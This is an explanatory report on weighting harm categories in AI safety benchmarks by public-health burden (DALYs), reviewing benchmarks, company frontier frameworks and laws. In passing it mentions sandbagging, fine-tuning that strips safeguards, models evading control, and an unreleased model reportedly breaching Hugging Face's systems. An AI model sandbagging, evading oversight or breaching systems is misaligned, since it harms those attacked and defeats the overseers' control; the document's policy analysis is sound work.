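# Using Public Health Burden Data to Choose AI Harm Categories

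## What are an AI harm taxonomy and a burden of disease?

An AI harm taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm that AI systems may cause. Developers and researchers use these lists to decide what to test a model for, what to block and what to record. A burden of disease is the total loss of healthy life from a cause, such as stroke or depression, in a population over a given period. Epidemiologists estimate it for hundreds of causes in the same unit, so that a health ministry can compare a fatal disease with a disabling one.

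In practice many harm taxonomies are lists of forbidden outputs, such as instructions for a bomb, working malware, sexual images of children and encouragement to suicide. A burden table has heart disease at the top, followed by disorders of newborn babies, stroke, lung infections and diabetes. Both help people with limited time and money decide which harms to attend to, but they have little in common. This is partly because chatbots don't cause conditions such as premature birth. Most AI lists are also based on company policies, laws, earlier papers and their compilers' own judgement rather than on a count of who suffers what.

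### From a list to a test score

A usage policy is a company's published set of rules on what customers may not do with its AI models. A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully or could help someone cause harm. A safety benchmark is a safety evaluation with fixed prompts and scoring rules, so that anyone can run it on another model.

Suppose a usage policy forbids fraud. A benchmark developer turns the rule into a category, "fraud", and writes a hundred prompts for it. One prompt is a request for a text message that appears to come from a bank and will get an elderly customer to reply with her password. A tester gives the prompt to the model. A grader, who may be a person or another AI model, then applies the scoring rule: 1 if the answer contains a message that a fraudster could use, 0 if the model refuses or only explains how to recognise such messages. If 12 of the hundred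 answers score 1, the model's failure rate for fraud is 12%.

That 12% measures only the model's answers. It can be computed without knowing how many people send such prompts, how many customers fall for the result or what they lose.

Two decisions lie behind the final number on a benchmark, and people easily run them together. Somebody decides which harms are on the list. Somebody also decides how much each of them counts, though often without noticing. With n categories, the overall failure rate is

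S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where f is the model's failure rate in a category, w is the weight of that category, and the weights add up to 1. Take a benchmark of ten equally weighted categories and a model that fails 40% of the prompts on suicide and none of the others. Its overall failure rate is 4%, which looks reassuring. Give suicide half of the total weight and the same model, with the same answers, fails at 20%.

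Harms can also be weighted by accident. If a benchmark has 300 prompts on malware and 30 on suicide, and its score is a plain average over all prompts, malware counts ten times as much as suicide, perhaps only because malware prompts were easier to write. The hours testers spend on each harm and the failure rate at which a developer holds back a release also act as weights. A harm left off the list has a weight of zero, even if people consider it important.

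Listing a harm and weighting it require different evidence. Showing that a model can contribute to the harm at all may be enough to list it, but weighting it requires some idea of how much harm there is, which is the kind of quantity public health researchers have spent decades learning to estimate.

### The disability-adjusted life year

A count of deaths will not do as a common unit, because it gives nothing to conditions that people live with. The usual alternative is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life, through early death or through living in poor health. It has two parts:

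DALY = YLL + YLD

YLL stands for years of life lost. For each cause, epidemiologists multiply the number of deaths by the remaining life expectancy at the age of death. They take life expectancy from one standard table for everyone, so a death at 20 counts as the same number of years lost in a poor country as in a rich one.

There are two ways to compute years lived with disability (YLD). The first is to multiply the number of new cases by their average duration in years and by a disability weight, a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death) that expresses how severe the condition is. The second is to multiply the number of people who have the condition at a given time by the same weight. The Global Burden of Disease Study (GBD), a research collaboration centred on the University of Washington, uses the second method. Its latest full results are in *Burden of 375 diseases and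 injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025).

A worked example shows how the unit behaves. Imagine 1,000 people who each go through one six-month episode of moderate depression, and suppose that none of them dies. The GBD disability weight for a moderate depressive episode is 0.396. There are no years of life lost, so the whole burden is

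1,000 cases × 0.396 × 0.5 years = 198 DALYs

Counting the people who are depressed at any moment gives the same answer. If the episodes are spread evenly over a year, there are about 500 such people, and 500 × 0.396 = 198.

In standard life tables, a 20-year-old has about 66 to 70 years left to live, depending on the edition. Three deaths at that age therefore amount to roughly 200 to 210 DALYs, about as many as the thousand episodes of depression. Some readers will think this gives depression too much weight, and others too little. But using DALYs lets us compare a diffuse harm that would go unreported with three deaths that would each make the local news.

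The weight for moderate depression has a 95% uncertainty interval of 0.267 to 0.531, so the estimate of 198 DALYs could range from about 134 to 266, equivalent to two to four deaths. Severity matters even more, since the total would be about 73 DALYs if all the episodes were mild (weight 0.145) and 329 if they were all severe (0.658). GBD researchers therefore split the cases of a disorder by severity before they apply any weights. For some mental disorders, the split still comes from a 1997 Australian national survey, according to *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026).

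People also have more than one thing wrong with them at once, and simple addition could push a very sick person's loss above 1, worse than death. *Appendix 1. GBD data collection, modeling/analysis, and dissemination*, a description of the methods behind the 2021 round, gives the correction. Researchers simulate 20,000 people for each combination of place, age, sex and year, assign them conditions at random according to how common each condition is, and combine the weights by multiplying what is left of health:

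combined weight = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) …

So someone with moderate depression (0.396) and moderate anxiety (0.133) has a combined weight of 0.476, which is less than the sum of 0.529. The researchers then divide the 0.476 between the two disorders in proportion to their separate weights.

### Where disability weights come from

Deaths and cases can be counted, at least in principle, but the 0.396 depends on people's judgment, and GBD's way of arriving at it has changed a good deal. For the 1996 version of the study, a panel of ten health experts valued 483 health states in a group exercise, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. Critics objected to letting so few people, all of them professionals, set values for the world, and the GBD researchers later sought the public's judgments.

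The surveys behind the disability weights began in 2009 with household interviews in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and a telephone survey in the United States, followed by a web survey. In 2013 a European project added Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) pooled the answers of 60,890 people into weights for 235 health states.

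The main question was simple. Respondents read or heard short descriptions, in everyday words, of two imaginary people with different health problems, and said which of the two was healthier. They never had to put a number on anything. The numbers come from how much respondents disagree. If they split evenly over a pair, the two states must involve a similar loss of health; if nearly all of them pick the same person, the states must be far apart. The statistical model for this, a probit regression, gives each state a position v on a line and assumes that

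P(A judged healthier than B) = Φ(v_A − v_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. An even split means a distance of zero, and an 84% majority means a distance of one unit.

This fixes the spacing between states but not where full health and death lie on the line. To place them, Salomon and colleagues asked only some of the web respondents which of two health programmes does more good. One saves 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly. The other spares a larger number, say 2,000, an illness that is not fatal but leaves them disabled for life. Someone who considers the programmes equal is in effect giving the disabling illness a weight of 0.5. The researchers used the answers to convert positions on the line of paired comparisons to the scale from 0 to 1.

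The resulting weights range from 0.003 for mildly impaired distance vision to 0.778 for acute schizophrenia. Moderate depression (0.396) falls between moderate dementia (0.377) and severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (0.408).

The weights depend heavily on how the survey describes a health problem, although individual respondents were fairly consistent. Of 7,810 respondents who saw the same pair twice, 71% gave the same answer. It made little difference whether the problem was supposed to last a week or a lifetime. In the 2010 surveys, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033. After the researchers added to the description that such a person has trouble communicating and relating to others, the weight rose to 0.215. The weight for treated spinal injury below the neck rose from 0.047 to 0.296 once the description mentioned incontinence.

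Experts still help shape what the public judges. *Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year* reports that, for depression, members of the GBD expert group on mental disorders chose the health states and wrote the lay descriptions that the public then judged.

The link between disability and death is a weak point in the weights. Salomon and colleagues discarded the European answers to the question about health programmes because a separate analysis suggested that they were not valid. Every weight is therefore anchored to death using only the earlier web survey, in which 93% of respondents had a higher education. The comparison of a thousand depressive episodes with three deaths depends on this anchoring, which comes from a narrower group than the full 60,890 respondents.

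Severity ratings also differ between countries. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey of 37,318 people who answered the same types of question. The Japanese weights broadly correlated with the GBD ones, but they differed by more than a factor of two for 55 of 226 comparable health states. Anyone who borrows disability weights to compare AI harms should expect errors of that size and not read much into a smaller gap between two categories.

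The respondents judged who was healthier, not who was worse off in life. The GBD researchers intended this, and it has drawn criticism.

### What the current estimates show

The GBD 2023 round drew on more than 310,000 data sources, including death registers, household surveys and hospital records, and filled the gaps with statistical models. It estimates the world's total burden in 2023 at about 2.80 billion DALYs, 65% from early death and 35% from life in poor health. The total was 6.1% higher than in 2010, but only because the population had grown and aged. The age-standardised rate, which removes both effects, fell by 12.6%.

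GBD 2023 ranks the causes as follows. The last two rows come from further down the ranking and are included because self-harm and violence are familiar headings in AI safety tests.

| Rank in 2023 | Cause | DALYs, millions (95% interval) | Change in age-standardised rate, 2010–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ischaemic heart disease | 193 (176–209) | −13.2% |
| 2 | Neonatal disorders | 170 (159–183) | −16.5% |
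| 3 | Stroke | 157 (141–172) | −20.5% |
| 4 | Lower respiratory infections | 98.7 (87.7–112) | −24.8% |
| 5 | Diabetes | 90.2 (75.2–107) | +14.9% |
| 6 | Road injuries | 75.3 (59.8–89.2) | −13.3% |
| 7 | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 74.9 (66.2–86.9) | −17.0% |
| 8 | Falls | 74.3 (58.9–95.0) | −11.8% |
| 9 | Low back pain | 70.4 (49.7–95.1) | −4.9% |
| 10 | Diarrhoeal diseases | 56.5 (43.8–72.7) | −49.1% |
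| 11 | Depressive disorders | 56.0 (38.2–80.3) | +26.3% |
| 12 | Anxiety disorders | 55.4 (36.4–81.3) | +62.8% |
| 25 | Self-harm | 35.2 (30.7–39.5) | −14.4% |
| 26 | Interpersonal violence | 30.2 (26.7–35.3) | −12.4% |

The collaborators assign nearly half of the total burden to 88 risk factors, such as high blood pressure and smoking.

Anxiety and depression stand out because they got worse while health in general improved. In 2010 depressive disorders ranked 20th and anxiety disorders 25th. Together they now account for some 111 million DALYs a year, about 4% of the total. Almost none of this burden comes from deaths, because anorexia nervosa is the only mental disorder that GBD accepts as an underlying cause of death. GBD counts suicides by people with depression under self-harm. Anyone who used the figure for depression to judge how much an AI model's handling of despairing users matters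 would therefore miss all of those deaths.

The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. For anxiety, the interval runs from 34% to 107.5%. The estimates depend on models where survey data are sparse. The inputs to the Mental Disorder Collaborators' anxiety model include the share of people who reported worry in a Gallup poll and the death rate from COVID-19. The Collaborators also moved anxiety and major depression to a new modelling tool in this round. They hold that the pandemic raised the prevalence of both disorders, which is a reason not to attribute the whole increase to a technology that arrived at about the same time.

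The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes an alternative to GBD, the Global Health Estimates. The latest edition, released on 2 October 2026, covers 2000 to 2023 (WHO, 2026). It tracks more than 160 diseases and injuries (Anderson, 2026), compared with 375 in GBD. The two sets of estimates broadly agree. In both, heart disease ranks first and mental disorders are getting worse.

The WHO and GBD estimates differ in the amounts. *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (Global Issues, 2026) reports WHO's estimate that ischaemic heart disease caused the loss of 210 million healthy years, which is 17 million more than the GBD estimate and just outside its uncertainty interval. A different count of deaths or a standard life table with longer life expectancies could produce such a gap. WHO also reports that between 2019 and 2023 the rate of healthy life lost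 rose by about 20% for depressive disorders and nearly 45% for anxiety disorders. Those increases cover four years and the GBD increases cover thirteen, so the percentages do not contradict each other, but they are not directly comparable. The two sources agree on the direction of change, but this agreement is not quite independent evidence, because in earlier rounds WHO took much of its material on non-fatal illness from GBD.

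Even the death figures change between editions. WHO previously ranked COVID-19 second among causes of death in 2021, but its revised estimates put it first, with 9.4 million deaths.

Switching from deaths to DALYs reorders the list far more than switching between WHO and GBD does. WHO ranks Alzheimer's disease and other dementias fifth among causes of death in 2023, with 2.1 million deaths. GBD ranks dementia 23rd by DALYs, because it mostly kills people who have few years left in the standard life table. Low back pain ranks ninth by DALYs, although it kills no one.

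### The proposal in a weak and a strong form

Burden tables sort lost years by disease and injury and have no row for AI, so anyone who wants to use them in AI testing has to connect each harm category to one or more rows. The next step is to estimate the attributable burden, which is the part that would not have occurred if an exposure (here, contact with an AI system) had been absent or lower. Evidence that many patients follow a model's bad advice about chest pain would be a reason to test chatbots on heart disease, but its rank at the top of the table is not a reason by itself.

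The weak form of the proposal is that burden should inform the weights. Test makers keep their existing list of categories and treat burden as one input when they decide how many prompts each category gets, how many hours reviewers spend on it and how much it counts in the total. If AI models contributed ten times as many lost years through self-harm as through violence, that would be a reason to move effort towards self-harm, but test makers could still keep a large share for another category on other grounds.

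The strong form of the proposal is that burden of disease should determine both which harm categories are listed and how much weight each one gets. Test makers would start with the causes of death and disability, keep those to which AI systems measurably contribute, and weight each by its share of the total burden attributable to AI. This could add harms that no usage policy prohibits, such as long conversations that leave an anxious user more anxious. It would also remove every category with no measurable loss of health so far. A developer might be glad to drop some of these, but they could include help with making a biological weapon.

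No work has yet made the whole proposal in either form. Its parts appear separately in epidemiology, risk assessment, AI incident monitoring and criticism of AI benchmarks.

The strong form goes further than the GBD researchers do, since they don't use burden alone to decide which causes to list. A scientific council approves additions, considering policy relevance and data availability as well as epidemiology. For 2023 it added five causes, including Crohn's disease and electrocution. How causes are grouped also affects their ranking. Mental disorders accounted for 171 million DALYs in 2023 and ranked fifth among the broad groups of causes. At the finest level of the classification, anxiety disorders ranked 11th, major depression 15th and schizophrenia 41st. An AI taxonomy with a single "mental health" category would therefore produce different priorities from one with six narrower categories,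 even if both used the same data.

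## Who chooses the harm categories in AI safety tests, and by what criteria?

No body like the GBD's scientific council approves harm categories for AI tests. Companies write some of them into their usage policies, and legislators write others into law. Researchers who build benchmarks pick from both and leave out categories that do not suit their experiments. The developers of the strongest models keep separate lists for the most extreme risks, with separate criteria for inclusion.

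### From a usage policy to a benchmark

Some AI safety tests take their harm categories from company rules. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, examined whether customers weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. The researchers needed a list of things the model was supposed to refuse, so they took the categories for their benchmark from the usage policies of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Meta, which had released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download.

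Their comparison of the two policies lists 14 OpenAI restrictions. Eleven of these became test categories: illegal activity, child abuse content, hate and violence, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violations and tailored financial advice. The researchers gathered 30 prompts for each category, 330 in all. Some came from two earlier collections of hostile prompts, and language models wrote others.

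Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade each answer. They gave it the prompt, the answer, the text of the company's policy and a scale from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for an answer that fully carries out the prohibited request. A model's harmfulness rate is the share of its answers that score 5. The company's policy therefore supplied both the harm categories and the grading standard. Qi and colleagues considered this a merit because such a test shows whether a company's technical safeguards match its contract terms.

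The researchers left out three of OpenAI's restrictions: tailored legal advice, medical diagnosis and treatment instructions, and high-risk government decisions such as those on asylum. They did so because OpenAI's models did not follow these restrictions. When given a patient's notes and asked for a diagnosis and a detailed treatment plan, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced both. It also wrote code to decide who gets into college.

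The omission suits their experiment, because nobody can measure the loss of a safeguard that was never there. It becomes a problem if other developers reuse the eleven categories as a general list of harms. Medical advice would then be missing because models gave it so freely, and of all the items in OpenAI's policy it has the most direct connection to the diseases at the top of the burden table. (Whether the advice does more harm than good is a separate matter, which a refusal rate could not settle.)

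Each category has 30 prompts, so political campaigning counts as much toward the average as child abuse content. Self-harm is grouped under physical harm with weapons, military uses and infrastructure, and its share of those 30 prompts depends on what the researchers happened to include.

Companies have rewritten their policies since 2023. OpenAI's October 2025 revision lists suicide, self-harm and disordered eating as a separate item, and still forbids tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy, which took effect in September 2025, instead treats health care, law and finance as high-risk uses. A business may offer these to consumers if a qualified person reviews the output and the customer learns that AI was involved.

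A benchmark developer who copied OpenAI's rule would score a treatment plan as a failure. Under Anthropic's rule, the score would depend on whether a professional had checked the plan, which the developer could not tell from a fixed set of prompts.

### Severity and prevalence as criteria

Some benchmark developers give their own reasons for the harms they choose. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) chose the five areas in *SimpleSafetyTests* based on the severity of the harm, its prevalence and the amount of earlier work documenting its effects. The areas are suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal and highly regulated items; scams and fraud; and child abuse.

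Severity and prevalence are close to the quantities that epidemiologists multiply to calculate years lived with disability, but Vidgen and colleagues give no figures for either when they explain their choice. They cite academic research on online harms and AI safety, the policies of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, and documents such as the World Economic Forum's typology of online harms. Much of this material is other people's lists, so the five areas partly reflect earlier choices.

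The benchmark has 100 prompts, 20 for each area. One researcher wrote them and the others revised them. The prompts are deliberately blunt because the researchers reasoned that a model that fails on these would probably fail on subtler ones too. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that real users may not often write such prompts. A harm can be common even if few users write the matching prompt. For example, someone thinking about suicide may talk to a chatbot for weeks and never ask outright for a method.

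Three annotators labelled the answers of 15 models as safe or unsafe. The results for two small, outdated models from 2023 show how much the choice of weights can matter. The last column shows the results recalculated with half of the total weight on suicide and an eighth on each of the other areas.

| Unsafe answers | Mistral (7B) | Wizard-Mega (13B) |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 35% | 35% |
| Illegal items | 40% | 40% |
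| Physical harm | 50% | 75% |
| Scams and fraud | 65% | 75% |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 55% | 25% |
| **Overall, equal weights** | **49%** | **50%** |
| **Overall, half the weight on suicide** | **51%** | **41%** |

With equal weights, the two models look the same. With half the weight on suicide, Wizard-Mega is ten points safer. This difference comes from few answers, with 11 out of 20 unsafe for one model and 5 out of 20 for the other, and it might shrink in a larger test.

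### Lists merged from laws and policies

Another approach is to collect every risk that a government or company has already named. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) draws on 8 government frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from 9 AI companies. The risks were extracted by hand and arranged in a tree, with 314 specific categories grouped under 45 more general ones, then 16, and finally 4: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) is a benchmark built on this tree.

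Regulators and companies often write their lists without reference to each other. A common taxonomy gives them a shared vocabulary and lets a reader check which legal prohibitions a company's policy lacks. The AIR researchers made such comparisons across the three jurisdictions and used Chinese companies as a case study of how far corporate practice follows government rules.

A risk is included in the taxonomy because a document names it. The number of the 16 company policies that mention a risk measures how far companies agree, not how many people suffer from it. The method also includes whatever governments want to suppress. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for instance, prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, which many people outside China would not call a harm. If a benchmark developer weights all 314 categories equally, each one makes up about 0.3% of the score,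 however much harm it causes.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, settled the hazard list of its AILuminate benchmark by negotiation. A working group with members from companies, universities and civil society drafted it. An early version from April 2024 named 13 hazards and had tests for seven of them. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has twelve:

- violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
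- non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy, and intellectual property;
- sexual content and specialised advice.

Companies have more reason to accept test results based on a list they helped write, and buyers can use the results to compare models from different companies. Negotiation probably also favours harms that all the participants already recognise. Health advice is again hard to see in the resulting list because it shares the category of specialised advice with law, finance and elections.

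All of these lists can be compiled without counting cases of harm. Their contents aren't necessarily wrong as a result, and suicide and violence would also appear on a list based on burden. But a harm that appears in no policy, law or earlier taxonomy is unlikely to be included.

### How a risk gets into a frontier safety framework

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer names the severe risks it tracks in its strongest models and says what it will do about them. Tests under these frameworks mostly measure how much dangerous help a model can give someone who seeks it, while usage-policy tests measure how often a model gives prohibited answers.

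OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about how OpenAI chooses which risks to track. It defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk must meet five conditions to become a "Tracked Category", for which OpenAI sets capability thresholds and prepares safeguards. OpenAI does not list what each condition excludes, so the right-hand column below is an inference from the conditions.

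| Condition | What OpenAI requires | Harms likely to fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Harms that seem to be rising for unknown reasons |
| Measurable | A capability test that closely tracks the potential for the harm | Harms that depend on the user's condition or on months of use |
| Severe | A believable scenario that reaches the threshold for severe harm | Mild harms, even if millions of people suffer them |
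| Net new | An outcome that people could not bring about with the tools of 2021, at that scale, by that actor or at that cost | Existing harms that AI makes somewhat more common |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could remedy | Slow harms that someone could still halt or reverse |

Three categories currently meet all five conditions: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI lists five more as "Research Categories", including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) and nuclear and radiological threats. This method is very different from counting casualties. Faster AI research injures nobody by itself, but OpenAI tracks self-improvement because new risks could then emerge faster than people can find and control them.

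Suppose that a popular chatbot made suicidal users slightly more likely to act. The causal path is plausible, and across hundreds of millions of users even a small effect could mean thousands of deaths. But suicide was common long before 2021, so the harm would probably fail the "net new" condition. It might also fail the last condition because, although each death is irreversible, the developer could change the model, so further deaths are not inevitable. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has similarly remarked that a harm which happens regularly is not "severe" in its sense.

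The "net new" condition resembles attributable burden in that both compare the world with one in which the technology is absent. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. Attributable burden, however, includes any excess, so an epidemiologist who found that AI had raised fraud-related suicides by 5% would count the extra deaths. OpenAI's condition requires an outcome that could not have been achieved before.

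OpenAI says it sets the bar so high because it wants the most severe risks to receive attention in proportion to their magnitude, and because it addresses many lesser harms elsewhere in its safety work. It also notes that experience with past models cannot reveal harms that have never occurred. This argument is part of a wider case for putting catastrophes first, and it is a serious objection to relying on burden data alone.

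A harm's absence from the framework does not show that OpenAI ignores it, but Tracked Categories carry requirements that other categories lack. If a model reaches the "High" level in a Tracked Category, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework sets no such threshold for encouragement of suicide or for dangerous medical advice.

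In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

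The company also promised to revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it did so because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The changes announced in August concern monitoring, alignment and security, and do not change the five conditions. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework.

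### Who decides that a risk no longer qualifies

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, which describe how an AI capability could lead to severe harm. It also recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. The company takes advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government, but outsiders have no vote.

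The people who choose the risk categories can also remove them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracked. The original framework set the Critical level for persuasion at a model that could produce content able to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its description of how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

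*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the change, grants that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society as a whole, but rejects the idea that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. It also reports that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, described the company's argument as coherent but unconvincing and recommended at least making persuasion a Research Category. A model's output is weak evidence here. It matters more that OpenAI had set a threshold for persuasion and then decided, on its own authority, that the risk no longer belonged in its framework.

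Experts disagreed about the revision as a whole. Fortune (2025) reported that some praised OpenAI for voluntarily publishing the framework, making its categories clearer and paying attention to emerging threats such as models that evade safeguards. Others were concerned. Under the earlier framework, OpenAI had promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk.

### Thresholds set by law

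California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will, in a single incident, materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

The model must also have done at least one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

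The threshold of fifty deaths is far lower than OpenAI's "thousands", but the requirement that they occur in a "single incident" excludes most of what a burden table measures. Fifty deaths at age 20 amount to roughly 3,300 to 3,500 DALYs. Self-harm accounts for 35.2 million DALYs worldwide. If AI models accounted for one ten-thousandth of that, a share invented here to show scale, the loss would be about the same as from the fifty deaths, but it would not meet the definition because the people would have died separately.

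The European Union starts from a broader idea. In its AI Act, a risk can be "systemic" because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That wording has room for a small effect on a very large number of users. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Signatories must always assess four risks:

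- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

Besides the four named risks, which are compulsory, developers must look for other systemic risks. The Code mentions public mental health among the things to consider, so a developer could treat a chatbot's effect on depression as a systemic risk, but the developer decides whether to add it.

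This list brought a risk related to persuasion back into OpenAI's documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. The framework covers the same four risks as the Code. It describes harmful manipulation mainly in terms of influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, so a chatbot that fosters one lonely user's dependence on it would not obviously count.

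OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability for the other three risks but none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. The argument has some merit, because manipulation depends on who is listening and for how long, and a set of test prompts captures little of either. The Code led OpenAI to add harmful manipulation to its list, but there is still no threshold at which a test result would hold back a model, though a legislator might expect a listed harm to have one.

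OpenAI's two frameworks define catastrophic risk differently, as the company warns they may. For example, a model-assisted attack that killed 200 people would pass the 50-death mark in the governance framework but fall well short of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's legal document also mentions only fatalities in its numerical example, although the Californian threshold includes serious injuries. Including injuries could make a large difference to a burden calculation, because people may live with their effects for decades.

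### The case for and against company and legal lists

Lists from companies and legislators have a practical advantage over a burden table because they can be enforced. A company can close the account of a customer who breaks its usage policy, and a regulator can act against a developer that breaks the law. A rule also identifies who has to act. When Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's models gave medical diagnoses despite its usage policy, the company could not reply that someone else was responsible for the harm, as it might if a researcher showed it a ranking of diseases.

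Rules can also change quickly. OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant, whereas a new cause of disease can't be added to GBD until its next round. A company could forbid a new type of scam within days of discovering it, long before anyone could estimate the number of victims. Laws also protect interests that health measures mostly miss, such as privacy and reputation.

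Critics reply that such lists reflect their makers' liability, reputation and interests. There is some support for this in AILuminate, which includes sexual content, defamation and copyright infringement, all of which can embarrass a company or get it sued. Companies may also ban political campaigning as much to avoid accusations of partisanship as to protect voters. Harms that arise from heavy use are more awkward for companies, since the remedy might be for customers to use the product less.

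This criticism is easy to overstate, though. Liability follows harm to some extent, because courts award damages for losses, and a company that fears lawsuits over suicides has a reason to test for suicide risk. The connection is weakest where the harm is diffuse. A family can sue over a death that follows months of recorded conversations with a chatbot, but it is hard for anyone to sue over a slight rise in anxiety among millions of users, even if that rise adds up to more lost healthy life.

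Companies sometimes consider the size of a harm. In 2025 Anthropic published an account of how it weighs five kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. For each, it considers the harm's likelihood, scale and duration, which groups it affects, whether the AI model caused it, how much the technology contributed, and how feasible it is to mitigate.

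These factors are similar to those epidemiologists use. Epidemiologists use likelihood, scale and duration to calculate years lived with disability. The questions about causation and the technology's contribution correspond to attributable burden, and feasible mitigation corresponds to avertable burden. But Anthropic published neither a numerical scale for the factors nor a rule for combining them, so two reviewers could accept all seven and still rank the same two harms in opposite orders.

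## How does public health turn burden figures into priorities?

Health economists estimate how much of a burden a particular measure would prevent, and then what each prevented DALY would cost. A health ministry needs these estimates because a burden table doesn't show where more spending would help most. Heart disease is at the top of the table, but the ministry may already treat most of the patients it can reach, and another million dollars might then improve health very little. The same million might eliminate a much rarer infection that has a cheap vaccine.

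### From total burden to cost per DALY averted

The avertable burden is the part of a burden that an available measure could prevent. It is often much smaller than the attributable burden. Epidemiologists can attribute millions of DALYs to air pollution by comparing today's air with clean air, but no government can clean all the air by next year. A simple estimate is

avertable burden = total burden × share of the burden among people newly reached × reduction among those people

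A programme averts burden only among people who newly get the treatment, because it does nothing for those who already get it. Dividing the programme's extra cost by this avertable burden gives the cost per DALY averted.

The figures below are invented to show how a smaller burden can deserve the money first.

| | Heart disease | Childhood infection |
|---|---|---|
| Total burden per year | 1,000,000 DALYs | 50,000 DALYs |
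| Available measure | A new drug | A vaccine |
| Share of burden among people newly reached | 20% | 75% |
| Reduction among those people | 10% | 80% |
| Avertable burden | 20,000 DALYs | 30,000 DALYs |
| Cost of the programme | $40 million | $3 million |
| Cost per DALY averted | $2,000 | $100 |

Suppose that the ministry has $10 million. If it spends everything on the larger problem, it averts 5,000 DALYs. If it divides the money in proportion to total burden, heart disease gets about $9.5 million, the infection gets the rest, and the country averts roughly 9,500. If it pays for the whole vaccine programme first and puts the remaining $7 million into the heart drug, it averts 33,500. (This assumes that the ministry can buy part of a programme at the same price per DALY.)

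The order of priorities can change from year to year. Once the vaccine has reached three quarters of the children, the rest may live in remote villages that are expensive to reach, and spending the same money on heart disease may do more good. The ministry still has to keep paying for the vaccine. A burden table shows only the loss that remains despite existing measures, so a disease can rank low because a vaccine works, and it would rise again if the ministry stopped buying the vaccine.

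Costs also differ widely between measures against the same disease. *Scaling up malaria intervention "packages" in Senegal* compared five combinations of malaria measures and found costs from $76 to $1,591 per DALY averted. The lowest cost was for adding seasonal preventive drugs to a basic package. The highest was for adding a testing and treatment campaign in districts trying to eliminate malaria, where there are presumably few cases left to prevent. The government could not have decided which package to buy by looking only at the total burden of malaria in Senegal.

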